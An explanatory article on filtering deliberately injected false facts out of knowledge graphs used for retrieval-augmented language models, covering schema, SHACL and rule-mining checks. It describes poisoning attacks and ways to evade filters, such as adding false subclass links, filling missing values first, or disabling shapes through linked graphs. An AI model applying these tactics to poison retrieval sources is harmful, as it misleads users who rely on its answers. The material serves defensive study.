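# Catching injected facts in knowledge graphs with schema constraints and error detection

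## Knowledge graphs, false facts and where a filter sits

A knowledge graph is a network of facts. Its nodes stand for things such as people, cities or chemical elements, and its labelled edges stand for relations between them. The phrase took on its present meaning in 2012, when Google announced its Knowledge Graph. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) name Amazon, Microsoft and Uber among the companies that followed. They distinguish these private graphs from open ones like Wikidata, which volunteers edit, and DBpedia, which programs extract from Wikipedia. Search engines and recommendation systems have long used knowledge graphs, and more recently language models have begun to look up facts in them before answering questions.

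If the graph holds a false fact, the model may well repeat it. Many false facts get in by accident when the graph is built, but an injected fact is one that somebody added on purpose. A filter is any check, or set of checks, meant to stop an injected fact before the model retrieves it. Facts in a graph have a fixed form, unlike sentences in a document. That could make injected falsehoods easier to catch than in free text, or it could mainly show an attacker what form to follow.

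### Triples, schemas and missing facts

A knowledge graph is made up of triples, each consisting of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. For example, (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) is a true triple. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a graph as $\mathcal{G} = (\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{T})$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of entities, $\mathcal{R}$ the set of relations and $\mathcal{T} \subseteq \mathcal{E} \times \mathcal{R} \times \mathcal{E}$ the set of triples. This definition alone allows any relation between any two entities, so (Marie Curie, born in, Radium) is as well formed as the true triple. A graph with a thousand entities and ten relations has ten million possible triples, nearly all of them false.

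The schema rules out the absurd triple. It declares the graph's classes and relations, with rules about which may go together. A schema might require "born in" to have a person as its head and a place as its tail. Radium is a chemical element, so the triple breaks the rule. (Marie Curie, born in, Kraków) is false but type-consistent, meaning that its head and tail belong to the classes that the relation expects, so a check on classes alone cannot detect the error. A schema written in a logic, so that a program can draw conclusions and find contradictions, is called an ontology.

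Schema checks have two weaknesses. First, many graphs have little schema to check against. Hogan and colleagues count it as an advantage of graphs that their maintainers can postpone the schema and let the data grow first. Second, the statement that an entity belongs to a class is itself an entry in the graph and can be wrong. An attacker who can first add (Radium, is a, city) may then get a triple that treats radium as a city past a check that would otherwise have stopped it. *Knowledge Graph Validation* (Huaman, Kärle and Fensel, 2020) distinguishes wrong class memberships, wrong values of a relation and wrong claims that two entities are the same, and reports finding no validation method for the last kind.

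Most graphs also follow the open-world assumption, which treats a fact missing from the graph as unknown, not false. This is hard to avoid, because so many facts are missing. Niu, Li and Lin (2025), in *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, cite earlier counts in which 75% of the people in Freebase, a large open graph, had no recorded nationality and 60% of those in DBpedia had no recorded birthplace. A filter that rejected every fact not already in the graph would reject nearly every new true one. But under the open-world assumption, a fact's absence from the graph is no reason to suspect it. Xue and Zou write in *Knowledge Graph Quality Management*, a survey of work up to 2021, that this makes wrong statements hard to tell from missing ones.

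If the graph has no birthplace for Curie, the Kraków triple contradicts nothing. Even if the graph already lists Warsaw, the two triples conflict only if the schema allows each person a single birthplace. That rule is awkward to impose because a graph may correctly list both Warsaw and Poland.

### How a language model answers from a graph

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches relevant material from an outside source and adds it to a language model's prompt along with the question. Zhao and colleagues describe the graph version in two stages. A retriever takes the question $q$ and selects a small part of the graph, $\mathcal{G}_q$. The language model then receives the question and the selected triples, written out as text, and produces the answer.

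Retrievers select facts from the graph in different ways. Some encode the question, the entities and the relations as vectors and take the nearest matches. Others have a language model propose a sequence of relations likely to lead to the answer, then look for paths in the graph that match it. One of the four systems Zhao and colleagues studied uses a small neural network to score each triple separately and keeps the top ones.

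If a user asks which Polish province Marie Curie's birthplace is in, the retriever finds (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) and (Warsaw, located in, Masovia), and the model answers Masovia. If the attacker adds (Marie Curie, born in, Kraków), that false triple combines with a true one already in the graph, (Kraków, located in, Lesser Poland), to give the wrong province. The attacker doesn't have to write anything about provinces. If the retriever returns both chains, the model has to choose between them. For someone as famous as Curie, it may rely on what it learned in training, but for an obscure chemist it would have little to rely on.

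KG-RAG and GraphRAG differ in where the graph comes from. In KG-RAG, the language model answers from triples retrieved from an existing knowledge graph, such as Wikidata or a company's own. In GraphRAG, a language model first builds the graph from a collection of texts. LIMSWiki's *Knowledge graph* gives Microsoft Research's 2024 system, also called GraphRAG, as the example that brought model-generated graphs into retrieval. Zhao and colleagues note that many authors call KG-RAG methods "GraphRAG" as well. The difference matters for a filter because an established graph usually has classes, an edit history and maintainers, whereas a model-generated graph may have no declared schema unless its builder supplied one.

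### Entry routes and filter positions

A false triple can enter a knowledge graph through a direct edit. Wikidata accepts contributions from the public. Zhao and colleagues point out that many graphs restrict deletion and modification more tightly than addition, so the attacker in their study may only add triples. An editor who adds (Marie Curie, born in, Kraków) controls the exact wording, including the city's identifier.

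In the other route, someone publishes a page that gives Kraków as Curie's birthplace, and an extraction program reads the page and writes the triple. The attacker has less control this way, because the program may pick a different relation, link the name to another entity or skip the sentence. But the program is built to produce triples in the graph's vocabulary, so a false sentence can become a well-formed, type-consistent triple even if its author never saw the schema.

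A filter can act at three points. The first is on entry, when it checks each new triple before the graph accepts it. Provenance (the record of source, author, extraction program and time) is freshest then, and a rejected triple does no harm downstream. But a busy graph needs the check to be quick, and the evidence that a triple is false may arrive only later.

The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a Carnegie Mellon University program that continuously read the web, filtered facts before accepting them as "beliefs". *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes the rules. NELL promoted a candidate fact to a belief when one component gave it a probability above 0.9 or when several components proposed it. It rejected a relation between two entities unless both were at least candidates for the expected categories. It also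 rejected the relation if either entity already belonged to a category that excluded the expected one. Such a filter would reject Radium as a birthplace if the graph listed radium as an element, but it would accept Kraków. NELL never demoted a belief after promoting it.

Periodic sweeps supply what NELL lacked. They check the stored graph at intervals and can compare triples with one another and with information that has arrived since. Between sweeps, however, the model still answers from the false triple. The last place for a filter is just before retrieval, when it needs to check only the triples relevant to the user's question. Because there are so few, slow methods such as a web search become practical for each one, but the user has to wait, and the filter may have to check the same triple again for the next question.

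### Accidental errors and injected facts

Nearly all methods for finding errors in knowledge graphs were developed to catch accidental errors, which are common. The most often quoted figure comes from the 2010 NELL paper, in which about 26% of the system's beliefs were wrong. After 67 days NELL held 242,453 beliefs, and human judges checked 300 of them, 100 from each third of the run. They found 90% correct in the first third, 71% in the second and 57% in the last, which gives a weighted average of 74%. NELL trained its components on its own earlier beliefs, including the wrong ones, which may help explain the decline.

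The 74% figure mostly reflects category memberships, such as "Cubans" being an ethnic group, which made up 95% of the beliefs. Only 5% were relations between two entities, so a sample of 300 would contain about fifteen of them, too few to give an error rate for facts like a birthplace. Later papers also cite the figure without its original context. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Knowledge Graph Error Detection*, repeat the 74% and equate it with around 0.6 million false triples, but 26% of the original 242,453 beliefs is about 63,000. The larger number presumably comes from applying the 2010 rate to a later, much bigger version of NELL.

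Extraction has improved a great deal since. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports a check of 6,014 triples that a language model extracted during 100 research tasks, of which 2.4% were judged anomalous. Most of these were only loosely related to the source text, while 0.65% of all triples had no basis in it. This rate is not directly comparable with NELL's, because NELL's judges assessed whether a belief was true of the world, while the 2026 check assessed whether a triple matched its source text. By the 2026 standard, a faithful extraction of the sentence about Kraków counts as a success. Better extraction therefore reduces accidental errors but does not filter out injected facts, and can even transmit them more reliably.

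Accidental errors tend to reflect how the program that made them failed. *Efficient Knowledge Graph Validation via Cross-Graph Representation Learning* (2020) traces real errors in NELL to their causes. In (Fred Goodwin, CEO of, Scotland), the program got an entity's name wrong, since Goodwin ran the Royal Bank of Scotland. In (two million people, is shorter than, Washington), it got the relation wrong, and NELL then inferred a second false triple, (Washington, is taller than, two million people). A type check can often detect errors like these. Zhang and colleagues observe that builders tend to fix the crude mistakes during construction, and that the remaining errors look more like (Bruce Lee, place of birth, China). This triple is false because Lee was born in San Francisco's Chinatown, but its three elements are related in meaning.

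An injected fact can resemble this harder sort of error every time, because the attacker chooses it. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the attacker can inspect the graph and, to avoid notice, uses only entities and relations already in it and adds only a few triples per question. An attacker who knows or guesses the filter's checks can look for its weak spots, whereas accidental errors have no tendency to fall there. A detection rate measured on accidental errors therefore can't be assumed to hold for injected facts without a separate test.

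### Kinds of method and measures of success

The usual classification of repair methods comes from *Knowledge graph refinement* (Paulheim, 2017), a survey of the methods and how researchers evaluate them. It separates completion, which adds missing knowledge to a graph, from correction, which identifies errors in it. Filtering is a form of correction, but it can also use completion models. A model trained to predict missing triples gives each candidate a plausibility score, and a low score on a triple already in the graph is a reason to suspect it. Even so, *SCEF* (2019) notes that most methods had served only one of the two goals. Completion is also risky because a program that infers new facts from an injected one multiplies the error, as NELL did with its accidental mistakes.

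Paulheim's other main distinction is between internal methods, which use only the graph, and external ones, which use outside evidence. Huaman and colleagues describe tools of both kinds. COPAAL, an internal tool, scores a triple using other paths in the graph that connect its head and tail. DeFacto, an external tool, searches the web for pages that confirm the triple and estimates how trustworthy each page is. For the Kraków triple, an internal method has only indirect clues, and Curie's ties to Poland may support Kraków nearly as well as Warsaw. An external method can find a biography, but it can also find the attacker's page that the false triple came from and count it as confirmation.

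Three numbers measure how well a filter works. Precision is the share of flagged triples that are false. Recall is the share of false triples that the filter flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of true triples that it flags. (When Carlson and colleagues report 74% "precision" for NELL, they mean the share of its stored beliefs that are true, which measures the graph rather than a filter.) Many detectors only rank triples by confidence. Zhang and colleagues, for example, compute precision and recall on the lowest-scoring triples. Moving the cut-off to flag more triples can raise recall but never lower it, and it usually lowers precision.

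Precision depends on how common false triples are. If $\pi$ is the share of triples that are false, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

A filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would work well on a graph with NELL's 26% error rate, where about 97% of the triples it flagged would be false. On a graph of a million triples with 100 injected facts and no other errors, the same filter would catch 90 of the injected facts but also flag 9,999 true triples, so its precision would be below 1%. Its operator would then have to either withhold about 10,000 true facts from the language model or find a way to check all the flagged triples.

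## Checking triples against types, shapes and ontologies

A type check is the quickest way to test a new triple, and many graphs already contain the declarations it needs. In the most common schema language, though, those declarations don't make a program reject any triples.

### Why a domain and range reject nothing

Most open knowledge graphs use the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a standard for writing triples. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes both RDF and RDF Schema (RDFS), a small vocabulary for describing classes and relations. In RDFS, a relation's domain is the class of its heads and its range is the class of its tails. A builder who wants "born in" to link people with places gives it the domain Person and the range Place.

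Under W3C's *RDF 1.2 Schema* (2026), a range declaration means that the tail of every triple with that relation is an instance of the declared class. A reasoner, a program that derives new triples from existing ones, therefore accepts (Marie Curie, born in, Radium) and infers that radium is a place, rather than flagging the triple as a violation. If the builder adds a second range, such as Settlement, the reasoner infers that radium is a settlement too.

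Inferring an entity's class from a relation's domain or range is useful when the triples are true, because it fills in missing classes. In an example from Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, an elephant lives in a zoo. If the relation's domain is Animal, a reasoner can infer that the elephant is an animal. W3C leaves it to each application whether to use a range to infer classes, suggest values to an editor or find errors. An application that uses it to infer classes adds a second false triple to the injected one.

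To get a contradiction, the builder needs the Web Ontology Language (OWL), W3C's richer language for ontologies. In OWL, a builder can declare two classes disjoint, meaning that nothing belongs to both. Suppose the ontology declares Place and Chemical Element disjoint and the graph lists radium as an element. The reasoner derives that radium is a place, finds that it is also an element, and reports a contradiction. The contradiction depends on four statements: the new triple, the range of "born in", radium's class and the disjointness. If any of the last three is missing, the radium triple goes through. Logic alone also can't determine which of the four is false. A filter on entry can treat the new triple as the false one, because the graph was consistent before it arrived, but a later sweep may have no record of which triple was added last.

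OWL is even less help with the Kraków triple. A builder can declare "born in" functional, so each head has only one tail. If the graph then contains both Warsaw and Kraków as Curie's birthplace, the reasoner infers that Warsaw and Kraków are the same city, because OWL allows one thing to have several names. It finds a contradiction only if the builder has also declared the two cities different.

### A SHACL shape for birthplaces

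W3C designed the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL) for validation instead of inference. A SHACL processor takes a data graph, which contains the triples, and a shapes graph, which contains the conditions, and produces a report of every violation. This shape covers birthplaces:

```
ex:PersonShape
    a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass ex:Person ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path ex:bornIn ;
        sh:class ex:Place ;
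        sh:maxCount 1 ;
    ] .
```

The `sh:targetClass` line selects the nodes to check, here everyone the graph lists as a person. For each person, the processor follows the "born in" relation and tests the values it finds. The `sh:class` line requires each value to be a place, either directly or through a subclass such as City, and the `sh:maxCount` line allows at most one value.

Suppose the graph lists Curie as a person, Warsaw and Kraków as places, and radium as a chemical element.

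| New birthplace | Birthplace already in the graph | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | none | passes |
| Radium | none | class violation, with Radium in the report |
| Kraków | none | passes |
| Kraków | Warsaw | count violation, with neither city in the report |
| Warsaw | Kraków | count violation, with neither city in the report |

The shape catches radium without any declaration of disjointness, because the SHACL check fails when the graph doesn't state that radium is a place. In a W3C example, a man works for a company that has no class in the graph, and the processor flags the company even though nothing in the graph contradicts it being a company. The check in effect drops the open-world assumption, which leads to some false alarms. For example, a correct triple about a chemist's birthplace fails if the birthplace is a hamlet that nobody has yet listed as a place.

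The count check is less informative because the processor only counts the values. When Warsaw is already in the graph and someone adds Kraków, the report identifies Curie and the relation but not which value is false. The same happens in W3C's example of a man with two social security numbers.

If the graph is missing the true value, Warsaw, an attacker can add Kraków without violating the single-value constraint. A filter that rejects any triple causing a violation will then reject Warsaw when an honest editor tries to add it. This attack is easiest on obscure people, whose facts are more likely to be missing.

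The class check also depends on the set-up. If nobody has listed Curie as a person, the shape never selects her, so the radium triple passes. The builder can prevent this by replacing the target line with `sh:targetSubjectsOf ex:bornIn`, which selects everything that has a birthplace. The check can also fail because SHACL allows a processor to apply RDFS reasoning before it validates. If the schema gives "born in" the range Place, the reasoner infers from the radium triple that radium is a place, and the triple passes.

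Shapes can also compare values, such as by using `sh:lessThan` to require a person's birth date to come before the date of death. Curie died in 1934, so an injected birth year of 1937 would fail even though it is a valid date. An injected birth year of 1868 would pass, although it is one year off. A builder can also close a shape to permit only the relations it lists. That limits what an attacker can attach to a person, but it also flags any legitimate relation the builder forgot to list.

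### ShEx, PG-Schema and the current standard

Shape Expressions (ShEx) is a similar language for RDF. According to *Validating RDF data*, the W3C working group that began in 2014 at first expected SHACL to unite the existing approaches, but the two languages did not converge because of core differences. A ShEx schema, like a grammar, describes a pattern of triples around a node, and a separate map assigns nodes to patterns. ShEx also defines how to validate shapes that refer to one another in a circle, which SHACL leaves to each processor. These differences hardly matter for birthplaces, since a ShEx pattern that allows at most one birthplace would accept Curie's node with Kraków alone and reject it with both cities.

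PG-Schema, a 2023 proposal, covers property graphs, which many commercial graph databases use. Edges in these graphs can carry attributes such as a date or a source. PG-Schema can require a "born in" edge to run from a person to a place, and can limit each person to one such edge. A builder can choose between a strict mode, in which every node and edge must match a declared type, and a loose mode that allows untyped data. In either mode, Kraków would pass if it were the only birthplace listed for a person.

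SHACL became a W3C Recommendation, or finished standard, on 20 July 2017, according to Dublin Core, and that version is still the latest Recommendation. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), dated 28 August, is a Working Draft of its successor. The work is behind schedule, as a draft text in a mailing-list message from Nicholas Car gave January 2026 as the hoped-for date for the next stage, Candidate Recommendation. The new draft adds features such as lists of alternative classes, but the birthplace shape above works the same way in both versions.

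### What a type check removes

Suppose a graph has $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ entities, of which $M = 10{,}000$ are places, and one of those places is Curie's true birthplace. That leaves 999,999 false tails for "born in", and 990,000 of them aren't places. If false tails are random, the type check removes

$$\frac{N-M}{N-1} = \frac{990{,}000}{999{,}999} \approx 99\%$$

of them. It leaves $M - 1 = 9{,}999$ false birthplaces and has no means of telling them from the true one.

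The source of the errors determines which of these two numbers matters. A type check is good at catching slips like NELL's (Fred Goodwin, CEO of, Scotland), but an attacker who wants people to believe a false birthplace will pick a place, which passes the check. The check's recall on that attacker's triples is therefore zero, even though its recall on random ones is 99%. A public schema also reduces the attacker's guesswork by listing the classes that each relation accepts.

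The share of random tails that a type check removes depends on the relation. If 400,000 of the million entities are people, a check on "spouse" removes only 60% of random tails and leaves almost 400,000 false ones. A builder can strengthen the check by narrowing the class. In a graph with 2,000 cities, requiring a birthplace to be a city instead of any place would leave 1,999 false birthplaces for someone born in a city, but it would also flag the true birthplace of everyone born in a village.

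### What SHACL can measure

In *Is SHACL Suitable for Data Quality Assessment?*, Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2025) tested SHACL on a much wider range of problems. They took 69 data quality measures from an earlier survey and tried to write a shape for each, using only SHACL Core, the part that every processor must support. They recorded whether SHACL Core could implement each measure fully, partly or not at all.

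SHACL covered consistency (freedom from contradiction) far better than semantic accuracy (agreement with the real world). Of the ten consistency measures, it covered five fully, including membership of disjoint classes and correct domains and ranges, three partly and two not at all. It covered none of the five accuracy measures fully and only two partly. Those two, inaccurate values and wrong labels or classifications, both require expert knowledge, such as a set of known correct values. A shape could reject Kraków if its author already knew each person's correct birthplace and supplied it. SHACL Core could not detect outliers, so a triple that is merely unusual for its graph needs another kind of check.

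The consistency check covers the whole graph only if every entity has a class and every relation has a domain and range. Cortés and colleagues assume this but acknowledge that real graphs may not meet these conditions. The validation excludes entities without a class, so a graph with many of them could score well even if the check examined only a small part of it.

Also unlike a filter, the prototype by Cortés and colleagues uses violations to score the whole graph. For relations in which no two heads may share a tail, such as "has passport number", each relation scores 1 if it has no violations and 0 if it has any, so one bad triple has the same effect on the score as a thousand. Anyone who wanted to filter out the bad triples would have to find them in the validation report.

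### How Wikidata's constraints behave in use

Wikidata has the largest public record of type checks in practice. Its community attaches constraints to relations, which Wikidata calls properties. Patel-Schneider and Martin (2020), in *Wikidata on MARS*, explain that these constraints alert contributors to possible problems but do not produce inferences. A contributor may fix the problem or accept the anomaly, so a violation does not block the edit.

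Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata*, measured how often statements break five of the 30 constraint types. A type constraint limits the class of the head, and a value-type constraint limits the class of the tail. The other three look for missing triples. One requires an item with a certain relation to have another as well, one requires the inverse relation, and one requires a symmetric relation such as "spouse" to run both ways. The community marks each constraint as mandatory, normal or suggested. These are the shares of statements in violation in a version of Wikidata from around January 2021:

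| Constraint | Mandatory | Normal | Suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type (class of head) | 0.08% | 0.76% | 20.29% |
| Value type (class of tail) | 0.05% | 0.65% | 1.09% |
| Item requires another statement | 0.02% | 0.82% | 8.01% |
| Inverse | 1.99% | 2.79% | 4.55% |
| Symmetric | 0.56% | 1.25% | 6.55% |

(For mandatory value types, Shenoy and colleagues print 0.03%, but their counts of 5,380 violations and 11.44 million correct statements give about 0.05%.)

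Although the percentages are low, normal type and value-type constraints together had about 4.7 million violations. If Wikidata blocked such statements, and 10,000 of those violations were injected facts, they would make up about 0.2% of what it blocked. An operator would have to clear away the other violations before they could use type checks to detect an attack with any precision.

Much of that clearing could be quick, because a few relations cause most of the violations. One relation places items on the focus list of a Wikimedia project, and all 331,026 of its statements broke its value-type constraint, accounting for nearly 30% of the value-type violations in the study. When every use of a relation breaks a constraint, the constraint is probably wrong. For example, the relation "towards" was required to have a transport stop as its head, and all 64 of its statements failed. In 28 of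 them, editors had used it to record where the blood in a vein flows. Shenoy and colleagues suggest widening the constraint to include veins instead of correcting each statement.

The checks for missing triples have the same ambiguity as SHACL's count check. In June 2020, Patel-Schneider and Martin found over 3,800 spouse statements in Wikidata that had no reverse statement. Either the reverse statement is missing or the existing one is false, and the violation doesn't show which. A program that automatically added the reverse would give an injected marriage a second false statement. An attacker can also avoid the violation by adding both directions.

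Constraint violations are some evidence of poor quality. Shenoy and colleagues compared weekly copies of Wikidata from October 2014 onwards and collected 76.5 million statements that editors had removed and never restored. Of the removed statements under a mandatory type constraint, 33% violated it, against 0.08% of those still in the graph. This gap overstates how well the constraint detects errors, because editors may have removed some statements because of the warning. Removal also doesn't prove that a statement was false, since more than a quarter of the removals involved items that editors had merged with duplicates. Of the removed statements under normal type constraints, 85% violated none, so a type check would have missed them.

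### Strictness, exceptions and unreliable types

An operator can block a triple that violates a constraint, hold it for review or let it through with a warning. SHACL has three standard severity levels, violation, warning and info, and in W3C's new draft the processor's settings determine which levels make a graph fail. Before enforcing a constraint, the operator can run it over the existing graph. If 0.08% of stored triples break the constraint, blocking violations seems likely to stop few edits, whereas a rate near 100% suggests that the constraint is wrong. But if editors have spent years removing violations, new edits, including true ones, may break the constraint much more often than stored triples do.

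The operator also needs a limit on how many values each relation may have. If nobody has written one, a program can estimate it from the data, as Muñoz (2020) did in *Knowledge Graph Mining with Latent Shape Graphs*.

Some true facts break sensible rules. If a graph records that someone was born aboard a ship, the fact violates a rule that birthplaces must be places. The builder could add Ship to the allowed classes, but the check would then accept any ship in the graph as anyone's birthplace, even when the fact is false. Listing the one ship as an exception keeps the rule narrow, but someone has to decide on each case and keep the list up to date. Wikidata does both in its type constraint for "occupation", which allows eight classes, including animals, robots and fictional characters, and exempts one item, "prescriber".

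Types may be wrong or change. Shenoy and colleagues found 2.85 million cases in which editors had replaced one "instance of" statement with another. Hardenstein Castle's type, for example, changed from geographical feature to ruins. Editors also struggle to distinguish classes from their members. Of 935,000 removed "subclass of" statements, editors had replaced 444,000 with only an "instance of" statement. Such changes can make a triple pass or fail a check without anyone editing the triple.

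Attackers can also exploit class checks by adding false subclass links. A class check has to follow these links because few entities carry the general class directly. In mid-2020, Wikidata had over 7.9 million humans but only about 30 items listed directly as instances of "person", according to Patel-Schneider and Martin. By default, SHACL reads both class statements and subclass links from the data graph, which contributors edit. A single triple making Chemical Element a subclass of Place would therefore let every element pass the check for a birthplace.

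W3C's draft recommends that processors offer an option to read subclass links from the shapes graph, which the operator controls, in addition to those in the data graph. This option doesn't remove a link that an attacker has added to the data graph. The operator has to restrict who can edit classes and subclass links, or validate against a protected copy of them. A shape that forbids anything from being both a place and an element would also expose the change. That shape wouldn't stop an attacker from inventing a town and listing it as a place, because nothing in the graph contradicts that.

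The constraints need protection as well. On Wikidata, constraints and their exceptions are statements in the graph. SHACL keeps shapes separate from the data, but a data graph may link to further shapes graphs, and the SHACL draft recommends that the processor include them. Since a shapes graph can deactivate a shape, an untrusted contributor might be able to switch off the birthplace check if the processor followed a link they had added.

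In GraphRAG, an entity's class and the triple that contains it often come from the same text. If a page claims that Curie was born in a fictitious town, the language model may extract the town, label it a place and record it as her birthplace. The triple then passes the type check, which only compares one part of the model's output with another. An operator can get independent evidence by looking for the town in an established graph, where it would have no entry. This wouldn't catch a false birthplace that is a real city, such as Kraków.

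## Checking triples against rules mined from the graph

A type check accepts (Marie Curie, born in, Kraków) because it tests only whether Kraków is a place. The graph may also record Curie's citizenship, siblings and university, which often correlate with birthplace. Most people are citizens of the country they were born in, and siblings often share a birthplace. A rule miner finds these patterns in the graph, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. A triple that breaks a strong rule may be false.

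### How AMIE measures a rule

*AMIE* (Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues, 2013) introduced the rule miner of that name. One of the rules it found was

$$\text{bornIn}(x,y) \wedge \text{locatedIn}(y,z) \Rightarrow \text{citizenOf}(x,z),$$

or "someone born in a city of country $z$ is a citizen of $z$". AMIE builds such a rule backwards from its conclusion. It can start with citizenOf$(x,z)$, add bornIn$(x,y)$, which brings in a new variable, and then add locatedIn$(y,z)$, which connects that variable to $z$. Every variable now appears at least twice, so AMIE can output the rule.

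Trying every combination would take far too long on a large graph, so AMIE drops any rule that correctly predicts less than 1% of the triples that have the same relation as its conclusion. Galárraga and colleagues call this share head coverage. Adding a premise can never raise head coverage, so AMIE can also drop all longer versions of the rule.

Suppose the graph records 100 people as born in a city of some country. It lists 60 of them as citizens of that country, 20 as citizens only of another country, and 20 with no citizenship. The rule's support is the number of its predictions already in the graph, here 60. Standard confidence divides the support by all 100 predictions, so it counts the 20 people with no recorded citizenship against the rule, contrary to the open-world assumption.

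AMIE's alternative is the partial completeness assumption (PCA). If the graph records at least one citizenship for a person, AMIE assumes that it records all of them. The 20 people with only another citizenship then count against the rule, and the 20 with none drop out:

$$\text{standard confidence} = \frac{60}{60+20+20} = 0.60, \qquad \text{PCA confidence} = \frac{60}{60+20} = 0.75.$$

The assumption is safe for birth dates, since everyone has only one. It is less safe for citizenship, because a graph may list only one of a person's two citizenships.

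Mining is fast enough to repeat as a graph changes. AMIE took under four minutes to find 138 rules in YAGO2, a graph with about 948,000 facts. An older miner, WARMR, took 18 hours on a sample of 47,000 facts that AMIE handled in four seconds. *Fast and Exact Rule Mining with AMIE 3* reports a further speed-up of more than 15 times over the best competing systems, without sampling.

High confidence doesn't guarantee that a rule will predict new facts correctly. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics published the confidence of AMIE's YAGO2 rules beside their precision, meaning the share of their predictions not yet in YAGO2 that were correct. Galárraga and colleagues measured precision by checking predictions against a later version of the graph and checking samples of 30 predictions against Wikipedia.

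| Rule | Standard confidence | PCA confidence | Precision of new predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| If *b* is married to *a*, *a* is married to *b* | 53% | 92% | 100% |
| Someone who lives in a place lives in the area containing it | 18% | 18% | 90% |
| Someone who influenced *c* has *c*'s citizenship | 11% | 52% | 3% |
| People were born where they died | 9% | 23% | 0% |

The rule about influence shows a risk of using mined rules to filter triples on entry. When YAGO2 listed a person's citizenship, the rule's prediction matched it about half the time, but when YAGO2 lacked the citizenship, the prediction was almost always wrong. New triples often concern people whose citizenship is missing, so a filter that flagged every new citizenship in conflict with this rule would flag nearly all the true ones.

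### From a rule to an error detector

A triple is suspect when a rule predicts one value and the graph holds a different one. In the citizenship example, this happens for the 20 people whose only listed citizenship is of another country. Some of those entries may be false, but many will be correct entries for emigrants. Curie was born in Warsaw and became a French citizen, so a graph that lists only her French citizenship breaks the rule with two true triples. As with SHACL's count check, the conflict doesn't show which triple is false.

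Suppose that two of the 80 recorded citizenships are false and that both conflict with the rule. The rule flags 20 triples, so its precision is 10%, and it flags 18 of the 78 true citizenships, a false-alarm rate of 23%. If each person has one recorded citizenship, a rule with PCA confidence $c$ flags a share $1-c$ of the triples it can test. When a share $\pi$ of those triples is false,

$$\text{precision} \le \frac{\pi}{1-c}.$$

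If one triple in a thousand is false, a rule with a confidence of 0.75 can't flag false triples with more than 0.4% precision, and even one with a confidence of 0.99 can't exceed 10%. On a fairly clean graph, most mined rules are therefore too imprecise to justify blocking a triple on their own.

A triple is no more suspicious than before if no rule makes a prediction about it. For example, if the graph has no birthplace for a chemist, the citizenship rule predicts nothing about her citizenship. Such triples are common. If the graph holds 500 citizenship triples, a support of 60 gives the rule a head coverage of 12%, and only 20 of the other 440 triples conflict with it. A filter that flagged all 440 would treat gaps in the graph as evidence of falsehood.

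The citizenship rule can't expose the Kraków triple either, because Kraków and Warsaw are in the same country. A rule that siblings share a birthplace might expose it, but only if the graph includes Curie's sister Bronisława and her birthplace, Warsaw. The graph is less likely to have such details for an obscure chemist, so a false birthplace has fewer facts to conflict with.

### Negative rules and AnyBURL

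A negative rule describes a combination of facts that shouldn't occur, such as a child born before its parent. RuDiK, a system that mines both positive and negative rules, can find this rule because it compares dates and numbers as well as links between entities. Running a negative rule as a query returns every set of stored triples that breaks it.

A miner needs examples of false triples to learn what shouldn't occur, but a graph doesn't label any. RuDiK constructs them from pairs of entities connected by some other relation, where at least one of the two already has a different partner for the relation in question. Curie and Paris would be a suitable pair for "born in" if the graph records that she worked in Paris and was born in Warsaw. This relies on an assumption much like AMIE's, that a recorded birthplace is the only one. The pair is also a more realistic error than Curie and a random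 village, because Curie and Paris are connected.

Negative rules can catch some false triples that pass a type check. For example, a rule that nobody can be born in a city founded after their birth would catch (Marie Curie, born in, Brasília), because Brasília opened as Brazil's capital in 1960, long after Curie's death. The rule would miss the false triple (Marie Curie, born in, Kraków), because Kraków is centuries older than Curie. It would also flag some true triples, for instance when a graph gives the year a town received its charter as its founding date and people were born there earlier.

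AnyBURL, first published in 2019, mines positive rules by sampling paths from the graph and generalising them, whereas AMIE works through every rule above its thresholds. AnyBURL can produce the general citizenship rule from Curie's birth in Warsaw, Warsaw's location in Poland and her Polish citizenship. It can also keep some of the entities, giving a narrower rule that people born in Warsaw are Polish citizens. The user can stop it at any time and use the rules found so far. AnyBURL scores a candidate triple using the rule with the highest confidence that predicts it, so an operator can see the reason for a high score. A low score has no such explanation, since it may mean only that the graph lacks the premises.

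### Learning the usual types from data

A program can also learn which classes a relation normally takes, instead of relying on the schema. SDValidate counts the classes of a relation's tails and gives low confidence to triples whose tails have unusual classes. Melo and Paulheim (2017), in *Detection of Relation Assertion Errors in Knowledge Graphs*, show the advantage with DBpedia's relation "recorded in". Its declared range is populated places, so a schema check would flag a song recorded at Abbey Road Studios. SDValidate accepts that triple if many songs in the graph have a studio as their tail, but still flags the triple that places the Beatles' "I'm a Loser" in *Abbey Road*, the album.

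Neither learned nor declared types rule out Kraków. SDValidate also needs many examples and, by design, does not report errors where the counts are small.

### A classifier for each relation

PaTyBRED, Melo and Paulheim's own detector, trains a separate classifier for each relation to decide whether a pair of entities belongs to it. Each classifier takes as input the types of the head and tail, and also whether certain paths through the graph connect them. For "lives in", one useful path leads from a person to their spouse and then to the spouse's home. Melo and Paulheim published an extended account of PaTyBRED in 2020, in *Automatic Detection of Relation Assertion Errors and Induction of Relation Constraints*.

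The program treats all stored pairs as true examples, including any that are false. It makes false examples by replacing the head or tail of a stored pair with a random entity. It then keeps the 10 or 25 inputs that best separate the two groups, trains the classifier and ranks the stored triples by how wrong they appear. Paths of more than two relations never improved the results.

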